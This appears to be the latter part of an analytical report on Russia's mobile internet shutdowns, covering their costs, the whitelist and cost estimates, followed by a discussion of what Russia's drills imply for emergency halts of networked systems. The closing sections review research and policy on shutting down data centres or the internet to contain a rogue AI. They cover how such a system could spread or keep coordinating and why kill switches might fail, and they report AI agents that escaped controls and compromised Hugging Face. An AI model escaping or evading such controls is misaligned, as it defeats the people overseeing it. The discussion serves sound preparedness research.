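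This evidence is weaker than it looks. Officials may shut down the internet because they fear an attack, as Russian Election Monitor points out, and a shutdown that prevented one would appear in the data as a shutdown without an attack. Spider's Web hit bases across the country, so a region's distance from Ukraine does not show that its shutdowns were unnecessary. Critics had a better argument in the summer of 2025, when Belgorod and Oryol, on or near the Ukrainian border, had fewer shutdowns than Yakutia, more than 5,000 kilometres from the fighting, but by July 2026 Belgorod was among the most restricted regions.

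To find out whether shutdowns protect against drones, a researcher would need to compare how often drones reach their targets with and without mobile internet. Only the Russian and Ukrainian armies are likely to have those figures.

Sarkis Darbinyan, a digital rights lawyer, calls the shutdowns "acts of desperation" by regional officials who must show the Kremlin that they are doing something. That is plausible for the regions but explains Moscow's March shutdown less well. Vyacheslav Shiryaev, an economist, noted that no drones had recently attacked the capital at the time. He suspected that the president's security service was checking the city's surveillance systems for weaknesses, but offered no direct evidence.

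The state also has narrower measures. When a foreign SIM card joins a Russian network, or a Russian one returns from abroad, operators block its mobile internet for 24 hours so that a drone carrying the card loses its connection at the border. In late 2025 the government published legislation for a register of devices, which would let operators refuse service to unknown ones. In spring 2026 the head of the operator VimpelCom proposed keeping full access for customers whom an operator can confidently identify as human. If these measures work well, they weaken the case for cutting off everyone else.

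### What stopped working

**Payments.** Many card terminals connect to the bank over the mobile network. During the March shutdown in Moscow, shops whose terminals had no landline connection could not take cards, and some cash machines failed too. Russia's domestic card system did not help because these terminals could not connect to it. Shiryaev guessed that banks lost 30–40% of card transactions. In the Tver region in July 2025, according to Baza, a school bus driver assaulted a teenager he suspected of not paying. She said she had paid, but the driver's phone had not received the notification.

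People used more cash, though how much more is unclear. *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025) says that the amount of cash in circulation had grown almost fivefold in three months. That is hardly credible for a country's entire stock of banknotes, and Kolomychenko may have meant that it was growing five times as fast.

**Transport.** A woman in central Moscow told The Moscow Times that she could order a taxi over her home Wi-Fi but then spent half an hour walking around looking for the driver (*In Moscow, a Week of Mobile Internet Shutdowns Makes Life a Real Pain*, 2026). Couriers lost access to online maps. In Shiryaev's example, a courier who normally makes ten deliveries a day makes three with a paper map and earns 3,000 rubles instead of 10,000.

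Some lifts stopped as well. In *Moscow's Mobile Internet Is Back. But for How Long?* (Garvey, 2026), Mikhail Klimarev of the Internet Protection Society explained that building managers had saved money by connecting emergency call buttons through mobile networks. If the button cannot connect, the lift does not run. A drill on a test bench would probably miss this dependency, because people don't usually think of lifts as relying on the internet.

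**Health care.** People can still phone for an ambulance when a shutdown affects only data. If the cellular network fails too, as it did in parts of Moscow in March, someone who falls ill in the street may have to find a landline or a stranger with a working phone, unless their own phone can place an emergency call through another operator. This is an inference from how the shutdowns work, not a documented case.

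**Emergency warnings.** Residents of Chelyabinsk, a city in the Urals with many defence plants, complained that text messages warning of attacks did not arrive, and internet interruptions made the problem worse, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026). The regional emergencies ministry had created an app to help send air-raid alerts, but officials cut the internet most often near defence sites, where residents need warnings most. In Krasivo, a village 13 kilometres from the Ukrainian border with no siren or wired internet, residents warn each other of shelling by beating an old piece of railway track.

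**Business.** Small firms suffer most because they rely on passing customers and same-day delivery. A bakery that cannot deliver may lose half its revenue for the day, while a car plant with wired connections is barely affected. Some factories are also vulnerable, such as Russian distilleries that connect over a mobile link. They must report every bottle to a state database and are not allowed to run a production line without it, so they have to stop work when the link is down.

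Mobile data use fell by 22% nationally in the first half of 2026, by about 30% in Moscow, and by 40% in several other regions, according to figures from the operator SberMobile. Aris reports that operators' revenue had not yet fallen much, because customers pay for calls and data together and were making more calls. Much of the loss therefore fell on customers, who were paying for data they could not use.

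### The alarm at the Kupol plant

The most serious claim about the shutdowns concerns the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, which makes missile systems and drones. Ukrainian drones struck it on the morning of July 1, 2025. The regional head, named as Igor Brechalov in The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drone Attack on Izhevsk Kills 3 and Wounds Dozens More* (2025), reported at least three dead and 35 injured, ten of them critically.

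*Going dark* states that the authorities imposed shutdowns shortly before the drones were launched, and that "as a result, the factory's alarm did not go off". Workers and nearby residents therefore had no time to hide. The article names no witness, document or official who supports the causal link.

The timing is also odd. Izhevsk is about 1,300 kilometres from the border, so a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour would need six and a half hours to get there. A shutdown shortly before launch would therefore have begun in the middle of the night. The article may mean shortly before the strike. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones strike Russian defense plant in Izhevsk* (2025), the attack came shortly before 9:00 Moscow time, and the federal air transport agency imposed restrictions only at 8:50. That suggests a simpler explanation: the authorities noticed the drones too late for anyone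 to sound an alarm.

A shutdown could still have prevented the alarm from sounding. If Moscow's lifts depend on mobile networks, a factory siren might too. Investigators could settle this by finding out how the siren received its signal, whether Izhevsk's mobile network was down at the time, and whether anyone tried to set off the alarm. Without such evidence, the alarm may plausibly have failed, but the claim that the shutdown caused the failure, and so contributed to three deaths, is unsupported.

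### The whitelist

The digital development ministry announced the whitelist of approved services in August 2025 to limit the damage from shutdowns, and published a first version in September. In whitelist mode, a phone stays connected to the mast, but filtering equipment lets through only traffic to those services.

The first version of the approved list included the government services portal, state media and Russian social networks. The ministry later added banks, online shops, taxi services and food delivery. A service must generally have its servers in Russia and stop users from hiding their addresses or connecting through a proxy. This rule makes some sense as a defence against drones, since an approved service that passed on other traffic would restore the connection the shutdown was meant to cut. But the ministry also consults the security agencies on the list, and Human Rights Watch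 notes that Russian law requires all the listed services to share information with the state.

As of December 2025, companies had no official way to apply for a place on the list. Kolomychenko found that the only private companies on it then had excellent Kremlin connections, and that others complained of unfair competition. In April 2026, Vladimir Ryazansky, a head of a Moscow civic project, described a complicated bureaucratic process with no guarantee of success. There is still no single public register, and the lists vary by operator and region.

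The Moscow shop from the earlier example would probably not be on any of them. Even if its owner had prepared well for isolation, customers on mobile internet could not open the site and might buy from a large marketplace instead.

Even approved services often fail. According to Aris, CNews found in late July 2026 that the site of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, did not load on any of the four big operators' mobile networks while restrictions were in force. Approved services may fail because an app usually needs several servers, for example to log in, show a map and take a payment, and it can stop working if even one address is missing from the list. In March some Muscovites had no mobile internet at all, so the list made no difference to them.

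Kolomychenko argued in December 2025 that the authorities were unlikely to make whitelists the general rule soon. Russia has over 6 million companies and sole traders, most with sites or apps, and the filtering equipment probably could not handle a list that long. Many of those sites also depend on foreign servers, as the Cloudflare disruptions showed. The technical argument still seems sound, but the prediction has not held up well. The authorities kept the list short and left everyone else off it, and by July 2026 most mobile sessions in central Russia ran under restrictions.

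### How Russians have responded

In a March 2026 poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 77% of respondents reported problems with mobile internet over the past month. The share who thought the country was moving in the right direction fell from 73% in May 2025 to 67% in December and 55% in April 2026. Prices, taxes and weariness with the war probably explain part of that fall. Putin's approval rating barely moved during 2025. People may also be reluctant to criticise the government to a pollster.

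Few people could protest openly. Regional authorities in 40 cities refused permission for rallies planned for March 29, 2026, citing obstacles such as COVID rules, snow and tree inspections. Police detained at least 14 people in Moscow and five elsewhere. The Irish Times' *'Nothing works'* (2026) reports criticism from people who rarely fault the state, including pro-war reporters and regional governors.

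Most people adapted by downloading maps, ordering taxis by landline and planning whole journeys before leaving home. A man in the Vologda region told Pedler that he sent messages to his mother by changing the name of his Wi-Fi network. By October 2026 even state companies were going back to landline phones, according to Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026). Adapting makes each later shutdown less disruptive, but it can also do harm. Klimarev said that some businesses had closed and some people had left because they could no longer work remotely.

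### Estimating the cost

Most estimates of the economic cost multiply four numbers:

cost = output per day × share of output that depends on the connection × share of users affected × duration in days

Shiryaev (2026), in *What Are the Costs for Russia and the Kremlin*, applies a version of this to Moscow. The city produces about 30 trillion rubles a year, or 82 billion a day. Official statistics put the contribution of digital services tied to mobile internet at 3.5% of output. If every user loses access for a whole day, and all of that activity stops, the cost is

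82 billion × 0.035 × 1 × 1 ≈ 2.9 billion rubles, or about $36 million.

Shiryaev divides the annual figure by 350 days instead of 365 and gets 3 billion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Cost per day, billion rubles |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 |
| 12% of output depends on the connection, not 3.5% | 9.9 |
| The shutdown affects half of users | 1.4 |
| The shutdown lasts six hours | 0.7 |
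| Customers make half of the lost purchases later | 1.4 |

The 12% comes from an estimate of Russia's whole internet economy that Odessa Journal cites. It is too high for a mobile shutdown, since much of that economy runs on wired lines. The 3.5% is probably too low, because it leaves out businesses like the distillery and the bakery, which need a connection even though they aren't digital services. Shiryaev calls the 3 billion a minimum for this reason, but the real cost could be lower, because the calculation also assumes that nobody switches to Wi-Fi, pays in cash or shops the next day.

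The Internet Protection Society's estimates for Moscow cover a similar range. It put the loss at 9.6 billion rubles a day for a full internet outage and 4.8 billion for mobile outages at their peak. By April, when outages had become intermittent, Klimarev estimated 1 billion a day. The total for the 19 days from March 5 to March 24 depends mostly on which assumptions are used. At 1 billion rubles a day it would be 19 billion, and under the 12% assumption it would be 187 billion.

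Headline rates can mislead even more. The society also says an hour of shutdown can cost a regional economy up to 750 million rubles. But its minimum estimate of the losses for all of Russia in August 2025 was 26.5 billion rubles, according to The New Times' *In Russia, a new record for internet shutdowns was set in August* (2025), and Na Svyazi counted 2,129 shutdowns that month. That averages about 12.4 million rubles per shutdown. At 750 million rubles an hour, a shutdown would cost that much in about a minute.

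The most widely quoted annual figure comes from Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs and so has an interest in publicising shutdowns. It estimates that shutdowns in Russia cost the country $11.9 billion in 2025, about 60% of the site's worldwide total, and lasted 37,166 hours. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the site must be adding together simultaneous shutdowns in different places. *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies*, published by Eco-Business, reports that the site puts the number of people affected at 146 million. That is roughly Russia's entire population, although most shutdowns covered only part of a region.

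If the cost per shutdown in August 2025 held for all 11,900 shutdowns that year, the total would be about 148 billion rubles, or $1.9 billion. Top10VPN's figure is six times as high. The lower estimate is based on a figure given as a minimum, so the true cost may well lie between the two, but neither is precise enough to estimate how much Russia would lose in a longer shutdown.

Top10VPN also stops counting a restriction once it has lasted long enough to be considered permanent, because it assumes users have moved to alternatives. It stopped counting Myanmar's block on Twitter after a year. That assumption is reasonable for a single website. But if Top10VPN applied the same rule to Bryansk, where most mobile sessions are now restricted, the estimated cost would eventually fall to zero while residents still lacked full mobile internet.

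## What the drills say about halting networked systems on purpose

A government might want to halt networked computers in an emergency, for example because malicious software was spreading between power companies faster than engineers could remove it. Russia has spent seven years building and rehearsing central control of a national network, so its experience is an obvious place to look for evidence that a planned halt would work. The argument has three premises:

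1. A state can acquire the legal authority and the technical controls.
2. It can rehearse their use.
3. The rehearsal predicts what a real halt would do.

If all three hold, a government that has held drills can rely on its emergency halt.

### Authority and controls

Russia had the legal authority by February 2020, but Roskomnadzor did not use TSPU nationally until 13 months later. A government that waited for an emergency to start building such a system would finish far too late.

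Russia acquired control over traffic, so Roskomnadzor can stop packets between two machines, but its TSPU filtering equipment cannot switch off either machine. British politicians have proposed powers over the machines themselves. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency that poses a catastrophic risk. The House of Commons discussed the bill on June 16, 2026, with Sobel's clause listed among many others, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Members of the House of Lords have also called for such emergency powers, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

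A government needs more than legal authority and equipment to stop a dangerous networked system. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the case for a simple off switch depends on people being able to identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A government can pass laws and install equipment in advance, but it can't trace a particular danger until it exists.

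### Practice

Russia has held drills, but they are only a small part of its practice. Roskomnadzor uses TSPU every day to block websites, and some of the most revealing mistakes happened during this routine censorship, including a 2021 rule meant to slow Twitter that also slowed microsoft.com. A country that kept similar equipment only for emergencies would have to find such mistakes another way.

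Sobel's amendment would require data centre operators to hold regular exercises to check that they could receive a shutdown order safely and carry it out. An operator could do this fairly cheaply by moving customers' work to another building and switching off one hall. That would test the order and the switches, but not what happens to customers when there is no other building to take their work.

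### A data centre behind a closed border

The drills are limited as evidence about halting networked systems on purpose, mainly because Russia rehearsed something close to the opposite. Isolation is meant to keep domestic computers working while the country is cut off from the global internet.

Suppose a data centre near Moscow runs software that the government wants to stop. If Roskomnadzor cuts the country off from the global internet, the servers keep running, and the software can still exchange data with every Russian machine it could reach before, including those of other data centres, banks and power companies. The data centre might also keep some foreign connections, since Xue and colleagues found little or no TSPU blocking on the servers they rented in Russian data centres in 2022. Shutting off the mains electricity would not stop the software either, because the building has its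 own generators.

Isolation would be enough if the software needed instructions from abroad and had no other way to get them. Otherwise, officials would have to take several further steps:

1. Find every machine that runs the software, including backups and copies in other buildings.
2. Cut those machines' domestic connections so that the software cannot spread during the shutdown.
3. Contact the operators through a channel that still works after the cut, and prove that the order is genuine.
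4. Move essential services, such as a hospital's records, out of the affected buildings.
5. Stop the servers and shut off the mains supply, generators and batteries, which may require staff on site.
6. Inspect the machines before anyone restarts them.

Some of these steps conflict. Moving the hospital's records requires a connection that the software could also use, so officials might have to choose between halting it quickly and halting it safely.

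Sobel's amendment covers part of the list. It would require operators to install the equipment a shutdown needs and set up secure channels to the minister. Before reopening, a data centre would have to report on the incident and act to prevent another. Nothing in the public record suggests that Russia's drills rehearsed shutting down servers. The mobile internet shutdowns since May 2025 come closer, but they disconnect phones and leave the servers running.

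A successful isolation drill could mean that networked systems in Russia would be harder to halt. The better Russian services work without foreign connections, the less cutting those connections will do to stop software that is already inside the country.

### Whether exercises predict real performance

Most of the relevant research concerns public health emergencies. In *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014) drew on more than 70 exercises they had helped design and evaluate, 90 reports on the response to a pandemic and three hurricanes, and a panel of 61 practitioners. They concluded that performance in an exercise can be used as a proxy for performance in a real emergency only if the exercise represents well what could happen. They did not test whether good performance in exercises predicts good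 performance later.

Their panel described several ways an exercise can mislead. If senior officials stay away, the people who stand in for them may make different decisions. If an important agency is missing, participants may make wrong assumptions about what it would do. Savoia and colleagues add that evaluators usually watch individuals but draw conclusions about a whole system.

Russia's drills are open to the same criticism. A real cut-off would also depend on thousands of small operators and website owners, whom the 2021 drill apparently left out. Sokolov's 2019 claim of readiness rested on much narrower tests.

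Savoia and colleagues also distinguish between exercises meant to show a supervisor competence and exercises meant to find faults. An organiser with the first aim has a reason to choose an easy test. Roskomnadzor's announcements of success are of little use unless it also reports the faults it found. Its secrecy is not unusual, however, as many American health agencies also hesitate to share exercise data for fear of public criticism.

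According to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries that had trained together reported that the exercises improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic, but participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* adds that nobody knows whether the usual methods of assessing exercises are effective. Exercises may therefore be better at teaching people to work together than at finding unsuspected weaknesses, which are the main danger in a network shutdown.

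A filtering device that discards the right packets in one drill will probably do so again, while a tired hospital team may not repeat its performance, so network drills may be more predictive than health exercises in this respect. But the device's performance doesn't predict how the businesses that depend on the traffic would fare.

### Test benches and live tests

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* reports that the recommended order is to start with a discussion, in which participants describe what they would do, and then move on to operating real equipment, because discussions are relatively easy to arrange. For a network, the discussion might be followed by work on a test bench and then a live test.

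A test bench harms nobody, but it contains only the connections its builders thought to include, so it reveals few hidden dependencies like the one that stopped Moscow's lifts. A live test exposes dependencies nobody anticipated, because whatever relies on the connection stops working. But the organisers learn about a lift when someone can't use it, and a similar failure in a hospital could kill a patient.

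Partial live tests are a compromise. Suppose organisers disconnect 2% of a country's sites, chosen at random. If only one site in the country has a particular fault, the test has a 2% chance of finding it. If 100 sites have the same fault, the chance of including at least one of them is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

A small test can therefore reveal many of the most common faults while leaving 98% of sites unaffected. Organisers can fix those faults before testing a larger area, and can stop early if something dangerous happens.

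Partial tests miss failures that appear only when everything is off. The Dagestan drill, for instance, did not test how Moscow's servers would perform without foreign connections. Restarting could also fail if a network operator needs software in a data centre to restore its lines, while the data centre's staff need those lines to log in. A regional test would miss this deadlock because it arises only when both the lines and the data centre are down.

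Partial tests are still worth running if organisers learn from failures and don't assume that a success applies beyond the places, services and hours they tested. Whether the benefit justifies the harm also depends on who bears it, and the residents of Dagestan had no say in the decision.

### Shutting down the internet to stop an AI system

Some researchers have considered a much larger halt, in which a government shuts down the internet to contain an AI system that has escaped human control. The most powerful systems already run across many computers, so they cannot be shut down at a single point, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

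In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assessed shutting down the internet. Vermeer assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe, and considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. The other options assessed are nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the system or compete with it for computing power.

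If the largest international carriers withdrew all their BGP routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these carriers are probably based outside the United States, and automatic monitoring on other networks might reverse the change. Vermeer notes that controlling only the American carriers might cut the United States off from the rest of the world, which is roughly the power that Russia's law gives Roskomnadzor over Russian networks.

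Vermeer thinks an attack on the DNS might be more practical, because nine of the 12 root server organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored answers would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use numerical addresses without looking up names.

The remaining method is to disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, as well as private links and satellites. Vermeer thinks complete physical disconnection is impossible in the time available, but that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic.

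All three methods would do serious harm, because industrial control systems, finance, public safety and the armed forces rely on the internet. They would only contain the AI system, and people would still have to remove it from the machines it had reached, coordinating that work without the internet. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI system that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together beforehand and concentrate on prevention. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to them.

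Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, who had peer-reviewed the RAND study, replied that a shutdown does not have to be complete to be useful, although the AI system would probably continue to spread. The slowdown of Twitter in 2021 gives an idea of what partial disruption could achieve. If an AI system's files took up one terabyte, sending a copy at 150 kilobits per second would take

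8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 150,000 bits per second ≈ 53 million seconds, or about 20 months.

A thousand parallel connections would cut this to about 15 hours. A ten-kilobyte message to an existing copy would take only half a second. Slowing the network could therefore delay the spread of a large system but would do little to stop existing copies from coordinating.

Gruetzemacher proposes matching the response to the damage. Officials would first isolate particular systems or a single data centre. If that failed, they could shut down networks and groups of data centres, and as a last resort cut electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. For accidents, such as AI programs interacting too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. In either case, officials should remove the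 threat before reconnecting anything, because a hidden copy could restart once the network returned.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a halt if they expect society to survive it, and recommends securing food, medicine and power supplies in advance. The most useful part of Russia's experience for preparing for a halt is the search for hidden dependencies, although officials have published little of what they found.

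In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider AI systems that remain inside data centres relatively straightforward to shut down, but doubt that anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely to personal computers. They want authorities to track AI chips in advance, for much the same reason that Russia registers cross-border links.

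Companies can also act before a government needs to intervene in the network. OpenAI told Axios that it wants fully automatic shutdown procedures for severe incidents. It had overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise rehearsed the political response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers. They needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response, and many thought current capabilities were inadequate. A discussion like this can expose a missing plan without showing whether a shutdown order would work.

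### Emergency controls and censorship

Russia's use of TSPU shows that equipment that can stop dangerous traffic can also block a newspaper. Gruetzemacher recommends that countries prepare to divide their national networks into segments during an AI emergency. Depending on the design, a government that did so could gain much of the power Roskomnadzor already has.

A power to shut down data centres is a clumsier censorship tool than a filter, which can block a single website. Closing a data centre takes down every customer's site and is hard to hide. It could still silence a publisher that had no servers elsewhere.

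Sobel's amendment includes safeguards that Russia's rules for centralised management lack. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure posing a catastrophic risk, and would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If the minister closed premises or turned off systems to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation. These checks come after the shutdown, which is reasonable in an emergency that may last minutes. However, they protect the public only while Parliament and the courts are willing to overrule the government.
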